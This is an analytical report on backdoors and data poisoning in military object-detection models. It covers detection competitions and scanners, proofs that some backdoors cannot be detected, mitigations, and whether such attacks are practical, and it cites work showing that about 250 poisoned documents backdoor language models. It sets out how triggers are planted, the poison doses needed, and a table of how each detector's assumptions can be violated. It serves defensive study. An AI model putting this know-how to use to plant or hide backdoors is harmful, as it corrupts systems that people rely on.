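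The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2019 because organizations often obtain models from outside without seeing the training data. Its initial scope did not include screening datasets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, describes a series of competitions in which research teams submitted detection programs and NIST ran each one on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

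Trained models can be screened for poison by weight analysis or trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any image. It is fast but worked less well on large networks. Trigger reconstruction takes more computing and was arguably the most successful approach.

Object detectors were hard to scan because the search has to cover every pair of true and false classes and every box. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, from a team led by Purdue University, met the limit by first narrowing the search to the few most likely class pairs. It then tries to change the class of all boxes at once for a few steps and continues only with the boxes that respond most. It also restricts the patch to a polygon, which someone could print and attach to an object.

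In tests on 594 detectors, 290 of which had a backdoor, ODSCAN's accuracy averaged 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. Purdue's AUROC in the two object-detection rounds was 0.96 and 0.93. The second score is more informative because the first round used only two network designs and one dataset. No model in these rounds is known to have come from an armed force.

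Reese and colleagues also report several reasons to expect lower scores outside the competition. In image classification, a program that did well in one round often did badly on models from another. Some teams' early entries scored very well on the public practice models and poorly on the hidden ones. Detection was also sensitive to how long and how fast the tested model had been trained. Combining programs from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

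Weak backdoors may be harder to find. In one language-model round, four programs scored perfectly on models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In a question-answering round, scores dropped only slightly. The result may not carry over to images, but it matters for military detectors because the backdoors TNO planted often worked less than half the time.

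Clean models raised false alarms because they had learned shortcuts on their own, such as linking cows with grass. A small patch can exploit such a shortcut just as it exploits a planted backdoor, and the ODSCAN paper reports patches that fooled clean detectors more than half the time. Ex-Ray is designed to reduce these false alarms by checking whether the reconstructed patch merely adds the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If a patch makes a truck look like a tank by adding a gun barrel, it probably does not reveal a backdoor.

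The base-rate problem applies to models too. If 1 delivered model in 100 had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, only about 8 percent of the flagged models would have one. However, an analyst can examine the reconstructed trigger, though how recognizable it is varies widely. In a 2024 competition, 100 people chose from eight options what a reconstructed trigger showed. With FEUD, an image-generating method that had the second-highest recognition rate, 92 percent recognized a clownfish and 85 percent a fork, but only 17 percent a strawberry and 3 percent an apple.

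More recent methods for object detectors also examine how the detector reacts to particular images. TRACE places an image's content against different backgrounds, assuming that a trigger will keep producing the same result while ordinary detections change more. Its AUROC on COCO was 0.924 for YOLO, 0.883 for Faster R-CNN and 0.846 for DETR. For DETR, it fell to 0.774 on PASCAL VOC. DETOUR searches across positions, sizes and viewpoints, which comes closer to the conditions a drone would encounter. Another 2026 method compares the detector's raw predictions before the detector merges overlapping boxes.

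Finding a backdoor does not remove it, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. For a military buyer with access to the training images, a reconstructed trigger may be most useful for searching those images. If the same mark appears in 300 pictures from one supplier, the buyer has a reason to question all of that supplier's data.

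### A backdoor and an ordinary feature can be identical

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect every backdoor from the training data alone. For example, the 400 launcher photographs might show a white triangle because the brigade always paints its launchers that way, or because an opponent arranged the triangles so that a model would learn them. If the files and labels are identical in both cases, any program that examines only the dataset must give the same result for both, and it will be wrong in one of them, however much computing power it has.

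Every working detector must therefore assume something about clean data or about the attack. The paper shows that existing defenses do this, often without stating it. The assumptions behind the methods in this section, and ways to violate them, include:

| Method | What it assumes | What could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | The trigger is harder to rebuild than anything in ordinary pictures | A small or low-contrast patch |
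| Activation clustering | Poisoned images form a separate group within their class | A class with natural subgroups |
| Spectral signatures | Poison causes the greatest variation within its class | A few poisoned images in a varied class |
| Trigger reconstruction | One small, consistent pattern causes the error | A trigger made of several interacting objects |
| TRACE | The trigger has the same effect against any background | A trigger that depends on the scene |

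The argument does not rule out detection by a developer who has outside knowledge, such as a small set of images that trusted people took and checked. Someone who knows what a tank looks like can recognize a false label, even if a program with only the dataset could not. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves build a detector by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and prove that it works under that assumption.

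Even so, the developer can fix the problem by adding counterexamples to the triangle. This works whether or not an attacker planted it, although the developer would still not know whether to report an attack.

### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different limit on screening. The attacker trains the model for someone else and keeps a secret key, which lets them alter almost any input slightly so that the model gives a chosen output.

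The first construction uses a digital signature, as signing cameras do. The attacker adds a component that reads part of the input as a signature on the rest and changes the model's output if the signature is valid. Without the attacker's key, finding an input that triggers the change would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no computer can do in a reasonable time. Someone who can only submit images and read the answers will therefore not find an image on which the altered model differs from the original. Inspecting the program might reveal the extra component.

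The second construction also withstands inspection, but only for certain simple kinds of network. The attacker draws the network's random starting numbers from a specially prepared distribution that looks random, then trains it honestly on clean data. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to the complete network and all its training data.

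The proof does not show that poisoned images can plant an undetectable backdoor, because its attacker controls the training and does not need to alter any images. The second construction has not been proved for detectors such as YOLO. The trigger is also a precise change to the input values, which would be hard to produce by painting a tank because distance, light and compression would alter those values before they reached the model.

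The proof matters most to a buyer who accepts a finished model from a contractor, because a clean scan can't certify that model. The buyer can retrain the model on its own computers with its own random numbers, which removes this attack but leaves any poison in the data. The paper also discusses adding random noise to each input when the model is used, which may break a delicate trigger even if no one has found it.

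### Limiting damage without finding the poison

Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will happen. Several measures help even if every detector misses the poison.

A trusted test set reveals errors that occur without a trigger, and it can also be used to test suspected triggers. Suppose AutoDetect has flagged a mark on many pictures of trucks. The developer can cut out the mark, paste it onto 100 verified pictures of tanks, and count how many of the model's labels change to "truck". If 2 labels change with a clean model and 60 with the suspect one, the mark is either a working trigger or a dangerous shortcut, and the developer should not field the model in either case. The test can't find a mark that nobody suspected, and a pasted mark may affect the model differently from a painted one.

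Changes to training can weaken a backdoor. Truong and colleagues tested four forms of regularization, which adds a term to the training objective to constrain the network's internal representations or outputs. Regularization usually reduced attack success, but sometimes had no effect or made the attack slightly more successful.

Training on separate partitions gives a guarantee. In the method of Levine and Feizi (2020), Deep Partition Aggregation, a hash of each image decides which of *k* partitions it joins. The developer trains one model on each partition, and the models vote. One added image can spoil at most one model. If the leading class has *a* votes and the runner-up *b*, then *m* added images cannot change the result as long as

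*a* − *b* > 2*m*

because each spoiled model can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. With 50 models, of which 38 vote "tank" and 8 vote "truck", the answer is safe against 14 added images, whatever they contain. Altering an existing image can affect two models, because its hash may move it to another partition, so the answer is safe against only 7 alterations.

However, each model trains on little data. If a dataset has 500 launchers, each of 50 models gets about 10. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers on at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine added images. Protection against 100 would require more than 200 partitions, with two or three launchers in each. The guarantee also fails if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained network. The published method handles one label per image, so voting on boxes would first require deciding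 which boxes refer to the same object.

Partitioning by supplier suits military data better in some respects. If seven suppliers each provide the data for one model, a dishonest supplier controls one vote in seven, however many images it sends. Disagreement among the models can also show the developer which delivery to inspect first, as when six models classify a marked tank as a tank and the seventh classifies it as a truck. Honest suppliers may cause disagreements too, for example if one filmed only in winter. Partitioning by supplier also doesn't protect against an opponent's decoys if every supplier filmed them.

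Before accepting a system, an armed force can have a red team of its own experts attack it as an opponent would. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program for this called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA says researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of data poisoning, but under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield, and that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says there is no well-developed way to assess fielded battlefield AI for these vulnerabilities.

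SABER is meant to create a model red team and the tools it needs. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the team will test autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. These include a ground vehicle with color cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with color and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on several sensors, so fooling one camera may not be enough. The team will also receive differing amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much an attacker's access matters. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence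 (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems.

A red team can show that an attack works, but a failed attack does not prove that a model is clean, because someone else may have planted a trigger that the team never tried. The team can learn more by testing the screening itself. If it secretly adds 100 poisoned images to a copy of the incoming data and the developer's checks catch 60, the developer can estimate that about 40 percent of similar poison gets through. The estimate applies only to the kinds of poison tested, so the team should include false labels and filmed decoys as well as patches.

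## Whether poisoning a military dataset is practical

A red team that plants its own poison can reach the dataset, choose the poison count and try as often as it likes. A real attacker may be able to do none of this. The argument that data poisoning is a serious threat to military recognition models rests on five premises:

1. Hostile images get into the training data.
2. Enough of them survive the developer's selection.
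3. The model learns what the attacker wants without a visible loss of accuracy.
4. The effect survives testing and later retraining.
5. The attacker can exploit it at the right time.

The attack fails if any one of its five premises is false. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the attack would work about one time in three. At 50 percent each, it would work about 3 percent of the time. The real chances are not independent, since a single annotator working for the attacker makes the first three premises much more likely. An attacker can also try more than once.

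### Hostile images get in

Outsiders can tamper with training data through lapsed web addresses, captioned posts and scenes staged for a drone. Skeptics respond that most armed forces guard their data, and that an intruder who got past those protections would have better options than altering images. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organization RAND, note that an attacker inside a military network could also launch more destructive attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly says that, for someone who already has access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its model. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*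 (2023), part of a study of US Air Force testing, strong cybersecurity is the first line of defense against many such attacks, and probably most.

This objection applies to intruders, but much less to someone who posts a captioned clip that a drone company later downloads, or to a unit that parks an inflatable tank where the other side will film it, because neither has to enter a network.

Still, an attacker who can add images to a source may not be able to get them into a particular training set. Convincing fake images of military sites have spread across the web, and at least one scraped collection very likely contains some. But nobody has publicly traced a deliberately hostile image into the training data of a fielded military model.

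### Enough of them survive selection

Developers train on a fraction of the images they collect. Suppose an archive holds 5 million frames, an attacker controls 500 of them, and the developer keeps one frame in 50 at random. The training set then has 100,000 frames, about 10 of them the attacker's. The poisoning rate is still 0.01 percent, but the attacker would need about 25,000 frames in the archive to get 500 into the training set. Removing near-duplicates can discard an even larger share of the attacker's frames if they all show a single staged vehicle.

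But developers rarely choose at random. They look for rare vehicles, clear views and unfamiliar conditions, and an attacker who guesses what they need can supply it. If the developer keeps every frame labeled "launcher" because there are so few, all 500 of the attacker's launcher frames will get through. However, people are more likely to look closely at a rare launcher than at the ten-thousandth truck.

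The number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends on what the model has to learn from them. In the only published experiment on military vehicles, that number was discouragingly high.

### The model learns them without visible loss

Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors on their 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. In a chosen share of the training images, they blended a colorful patch into the top-left corner and relabeled every object as "military truck". They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide in 320-by-320-pixel images. They measured attack success on test images with the patch and the F1 score on clean ones.

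Averaging their results over the nine patch sizes shows a pattern that the best single results hide. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success, average | Attack success, best size | Clean F1, average | Clean F1 at that best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0 | – | – | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 21.9 | 28.9 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 42.6 | 52.2 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
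| YOLOv10 | 0 | – | – | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30 | 23.1 | 39.4 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40 | 42.7 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

With 20 percent of the images poisoned, the attack success rate never passed 10 percent. With 30 percent poisoned, it peaked at 39.4 percent in one result for the smallest patch, while the other eight sizes gave between 17 and 24 percent. The highest success rate, 52.2 percent, came from YOLOv3 with 40 percent of the images poisoned, but the model's clean F1 score had fallen from 94.2 to 71.5. A developer who tested that model on correctly labeled images would probably reject it.

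The team doubts that the patch caused most of the errors. On clean images, the poisoned detectors also called many other vehicles trucks, often as frequently as on images with the patch and sometimes more. What the trigger adds is the difference between the two:

effect of the trigger = share wrongly called "truck" with the patch − share wrongly called "truck" without it

If 43 percent of vehicles are classified as "trucks" both with and without the patch, the backdoor contributes nothing, and the attacker has only mislabeled two fifths of a dataset. The averages fit this explanation, since success rises with the poisoning rate, is nearly the same for both detectors, and shows no trend with patch size. However, YOLOv3 made the most errors with the 50-pixel patch while keeping one of its better clean scores for that poisoning rate, which suggests that the patch caused some of them. Training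 another detector on the same false labels without the patch would help determine whether it did.

Liezenga and colleagues cautiously conclude that patch attacks could threaten military detectors, but that poisoning attacks on object detection are currently "underdeveloped". They think an attacker would need trial and error to find a good patch size and poisoning rate, and presumably could not do this. Their dataset was small and mostly shows large vehicles from the ground, so the result might differ for drone video. At the same poisoning rate of 30 percent, the original BadDet attack reached a success rate of 48.5 percent on MS COCO and 75.7 percent on PASCAL VOC with YOLOv3, compared with at most 28.9 percent on the military dataset.

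Other experiments needed far less poison. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face recognition system with 5 poisoned images among about 600,000 (0.0008 percent). Their attacker knew neither the model nor its training data. However, that backdoor works only on one chosen input and pictures very similar to it. A military equivalent would make a model misread one photograph of a tank, and a drone is unlikely to take the same photograph again. A backdoor triggered by a pattern that works on many pictures, such as a pair of glasses, took about 50 images. That is still a tiny share of the data, but the result may not carry over to object detectors. Face recognition assigns a name to a face, while a detector must also find the object and can report its true class alongside the false one.

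Image-classification results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reran well-known attacks with randomly chosen targets and 100 trials for most results. Feature collision worked in 92 percent of trials in something close to its original setting, but in 51 percent when the victim's training included the standard random flips and crops. It worked in 7 percent when the team merely mirrored the target image. Another attack, convex polytope, fell from 88 to 19 percent with the flips and crops.

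The attacker's knowledge mattered even more. In one standard test, the team poisoned 25 of 2,500 fine-tuning images. The best attack succeeded 85 percent of the time when the attacker knew the pretrained network, but 8.5 percent of the time when the victim used a different one. When the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, one attack succeeded 26 percent of the time and each of the other five less than 3 percent. The team concluded that many published methods pose no practical threat, but that some recent ones are cause for concern.

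These attacks keep the labels correct and change the pictures only slightly, so an attacker who controls the labels has an easier task. But an outsider in wartime usually has access to neither the labels nor the victim's network, and so gets the 8.5 percent result rather than the 85 percent one.

### Rate or count

Whether TNO's result is reassuring for a large dataset depends on whether the attack must poison a fixed percentage of the images or a fixed number. Growth in the dataset makes the attack impractical in the first case but is much less of an obstacle in the second. TNO's experiment can't distinguish between the two, because every run used the same dataset. A rate of 30 percent in that dataset meant at most 437 poisoned images, and fewer in practice, since some of the 1,456 images were for validation and testing.

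| Images in the training set | Images needed for a rate of 30 percent | Rate if the attacker controls 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,456 | 437 | 34 percent |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 10 percent |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.5 percent |
| 5,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 0.01 percent |

A hypothetical dataset of 5 million frames might come from 50,000 drone flights, at 100 frames each. To poison 30 percent of it, an attacker would need to control what 15,000 flights recorded, or the labels on 1.5 million frames. No outsider could do that, and an insider who did would be easy to detect. An attacker who needed only 500 poisoned frames could get them from five flights.

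The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples, whatever the size of the dataset, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

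The toy model of a tank with a trigger helps explain why this might happen. Each time training shows the model a poisoned tank, the trigger's weight *w* grows by η(1 − *p*), where η is the step size and *p* is the probability the model gives to "truck". Adding up these steps, the number *k* of poisoned views needed to reach a weight *w* is given approximately by

η*k* = *w* + e^(*w* − 4) − e^(−4)

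The trigger succeeds half the time at *w* = 4, which takes about 5/η views, and 98.2 percent of the time at *w* = 8, which takes about 63/η. In this model, the result depends on the number of poisoned images multiplied by the number of passes through the data, not on the number of clean images. With TNO's 30 passes, each poisoned image would be shown 30 times.

Many training procedures also shrink every parameter a little at each step, which is called weight decay. Now clean images do matter, because the trigger's weight shrinks between one poisoned image and the next. It settles where growth and shrinkage balance:

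*r*(1 − *p*) = ρ*w*

Here *r* is the poisoning rate and ρ is the strength of the shrinkage relative to the step size. With an invented value of ρ = 0.00001, 500 poisoned images give the trigger a success rate of 99 percent in a dataset of 50,000, 57 percent in one of 5 million, and less than 5 percent in one of 50 million. The number of poisoned images matters most while the dataset is small, and the poisoning rate matters more as the dataset grows. The size at which this shift happens depends on ρ, which has no single value in a real network.

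False labels without a trigger compete with the correct ones, so their effect depends on their share of the class. If launchers make up half a percent of the 5 million frames, 500 mislabeled launcher frames are only 2 percent of the class. TNO's detectors seem to have learned mostly from the false labels rather than from the trigger, which may be why the attack needed such a high poisoning rate. A backdoor that works with few poisoned images depends on a trigger that the model learns separately from everything else, and TNO did not clearly achieve this.

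Schwarzschild and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether the language result carries over to images. They held the poisoning rate at 1 percent while enlarging the dataset, so the number of poisoned images grew too. The attacks' success should have stayed level if only the rate mattered, and risen if only the count mattered. They saw no consistent trend across the attacks, and warned against comparing attacks on datasets of different sizes by percentage alone. But they tested classifiers, and their attacks differ in kind from a patch with a false label.

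Several features of military detection make it less likely that a fixed number of poisoned images would be enough. A physical trigger looks different in each frame, so 500 frames from five flights may teach the model less than 500 varied documents would. A detector can learn the false class and still report the true one. Deduplication would also remove many of the frames. However, detectors usually see their data many times during training, and fine-tuning sets are often small enough that 500 images would make up a large share of the data. This could be tested directly by planting the same 500 trigger-bearing images in sets of 5,000, 50,000 and 5 million frames and training the same detector on each. Until someone does this for vehicles, the idea that a near-constant number of images can poison a military detector is conjecture, but defenders should take it seriously.

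### The effect survives testing and retraining

The mislabeling that BadDet needs is hard to hide. Liezenga and colleagues expect manual inspection of the data or a correctly labeled test set to expose the poisoning when 20 percent or more of the images have false labels. Their results support this, since even the lowest poisoning rate reduced YOLOv10's F1 score by an average of 4.6 points. Any poisoning that passes testing must also survive retraining on new images.

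A low-dose backdoor could pass the accuracy test, and the BadDet experiments suggest that it might survive fine-tuning too. Whether retraining helps depends on what happens to the old data. A team that adds new frames to its archive and trains on everything again keeps every poisoned image. If the archive doubles, the poisoned share halves but the number of poisoned images stays the same, so retraining weakens the backdoor only to the extent that its effect depends on the share. Training only on the last six months of footage removes all the older poisoned images, but it also discards useful ones, such as those from last winter.

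Hershkovitz adds that a poisoned model's failures can look like natural drift, which an attacker could exploit by causing small errors that build up slowly. This is plausible for a logistics forecasting model but less convincing for a tank detector, because people can see the tank in the picture themselves. He thinks satellite imagery is especially exposed, since neither human observers nor other sensors can check what a poisoned model gets wrong. This overstates the problem, because analysts can compare a satellite's picture with a later pass or a radar image, and the RAND team built its whole scenario around three kinds of sensor. However, few analysts have time to do this for every detection, and they have nothing to check when the model misses an object.

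Testing is the defender's best protection against crude poisoning but works poorly against a well-made backdoor. The National Academies recommend that Air Force testers go beyond conventional cybersecurity tests and directly attack the AI component's integrity and availability.

### The attacker can exploit it at the right time

Even after a backdoored model enters service, the attacker must show the trigger to a camera on an aircraft running that version of the model, and the trigger must appear large enough in the image for the model to detect.

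Zhang and colleagues tested a related attack, although they studied evasion rather than poisoning. They put printed patches on a Jeep and drove it through desert and brush while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The team had designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three target detectors. Added digitally to images, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the field, they disrupted detection when the drone was low but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which larger aircraft watch, which rules out hiding moving targets.

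The size limit applies to a poisoned model too, but the other findings are less applicable. The RAND patches had to cause errors in a model trained on clean data, which takes an intricate pattern. An attacker planting a backdoor chooses the pattern the model learns, and could use a coarse shape and include distant views of it in the poisoned data. That might let the backdoor work at longer range, but nobody has shown this with military vehicles seen from the air.

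Video gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a patch that worked on 99 percent of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second and unrelated errors. At TNO's best success rate of 52.2 percent, the attack would fail in about 14 frames every second. But errors in successive frames are usually related, because a model that responds to a mark on a turret will probably do so for as long as it sees the turret from that side. The detector could therefore miss the vehicle for anything from a moment to a whole pass. In a drone's last seconds of flight, even a short error could be enough for the attack to succeed.

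The attacker's gain also depends on which class the detector wrongly assigns. In TNO's experiment that class was "military truck", which is also a worthwhile target, so a tank mistaken for a truck may become a lower priority but still be attacked. To protect the tank, the attacker would need the detector to label it a civilian car or miss it, and missed detections are among the harder effects to produce by poisoning.

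An adversary can also use easier methods than poisoning. Tarps, decoys and smoke need no advance planning, and evasion attacks need no access to training data. In a RAND experiment on CIFAR-10, an evasion attack by someone with full knowledge of a small classifier cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent. An attacker with neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18 percent. Lack of knowledge weakened the evasion attack far less than it weakened the poisoning attacks in Schwarzschild's tests, although the RAND team warned that its model was simple and its results might not generalize.

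A backdoor can stay unused in a model for months until its owner needs it for an operation. Once analysts notice it, though, they can photograph marked tanks, label them correctly and retrain the model, and this repair can be quick. In RAND's radar test, simulated corner reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. A military backdoor is therefore likely to work well only once, and its owner must choose when to use it without knowing whether the enemy has already replaced the model.

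### Practical, infeasible or a weapon to adopt

Analysts disagree about the threat, partly because they are assessing different things.

Hershkovitz takes the threat most seriously, calling data poisoning "a practical method for contaminating the information base" of institutions that use AI, and no longer hypothetical. His evidence is strongest for text on the open web, and none of his four main cases involves a military system or a detector. The cases are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016; the Wikipedia and LAION research, which poisoned no public data; the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated articles where language models may collect them; and a research experiment on dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

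His pages on target recognition borrow from studies of evasion. To support the claim that poisoned training data can cause missed detections and friendly fire, he cites the RAND report, among others, though it describes tests of attacks on finished models. He also describes a sticker on a stop sign as a trigger for "latent poisoning", but in the paper he cites for it, Eykholt and colleagues fooled ordinary classifiers trained on unaltered data. These experiments show that recognition models are fragile, but not that an attacker can cause that fragility by poisoning their training data.

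Hershkovitz argues that even without a successful attack, commanders who suspect poisoning may slow their decisions, overrule the system or abandon it. If so, an opponent could benefit from a rumor of poisoning, and a defender's best protection would be records good enough to refute it.

Zhang and colleagues are the most skeptical. They found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply, because attackers need knowledge they are unlikely to have and simpler alternatives often work better. The team excluded tampering with data along the supply chain, so this finding is not evidence about poisoning. They also left decoys for later work. Their conclusion bears directly on the last of the five premises and little else. It also dates from 2022, and they expected the field to change.

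In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, urges the United States to poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. He proposes doing this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which would require a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He argues that poisoning is cheap for the attacker and expensive for the defender, and that it would make enemy commanders distrust their systems.

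Conti makes several concessions that weaken his claim that poisoning is cheap. He writes that the surest method is to use a compromised engineer inside the adversary's program, which is also the hardest and riskiest. He rejects the phrase "ensure misidentification" as too strong, and says only that corrupted data may make errors statistically more likely, especially alongside camouflage and decoys. He writes "This is not hypothetical" about placing agents in foreign laboratories, but supports this only with facts about where Chinese AI graduates study and settle, and gives no example of an operation. He also acknowledges that a poisoned weapon might kill civilians, and that the adversary could then blame the United States. The adversary might even keep using a degraded system because it still destroys things.

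Strom, another American officer, had similarly argued in 2021 that the United States should invest in military uses of attacks on machine learning, since soldiers can't frighten an autonomous weapon into taking cover and will need to deceive it instead. Conti writes that China and Russia are developing defenses against poisoning, such as validated datasets and anomaly detection, but he names no program or document from either country. The two officers' arguments for developing a poisoning capability don't establish that anyone has one.

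### No confirmed military case

None of these writers cites a confirmed case in which someone poisoned the training data of a military recognition model. Hershkovitz's section on military systems describes possible consequences and names no incident. Conti argues for operations on legal and strategic grounds but does not claim that they have happened. Liezenga and colleagues poisoned their own dataset, and DARPA has said that no one has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

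The lack of publicly reported cases is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred. A victim would have to notice the poisoning and establish that it was deliberate, and both victim and attacker would then have reason to keep it secret. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent belief that someone has poisoned at least one military dataset, and thinks the public would have learned of it only one time in ten. The lack of reports should lower that belief only to about 18 percent. It is stronger evidence against crude attacks that wreck a model's accuracy across many users, because those would have been harder to conceal.
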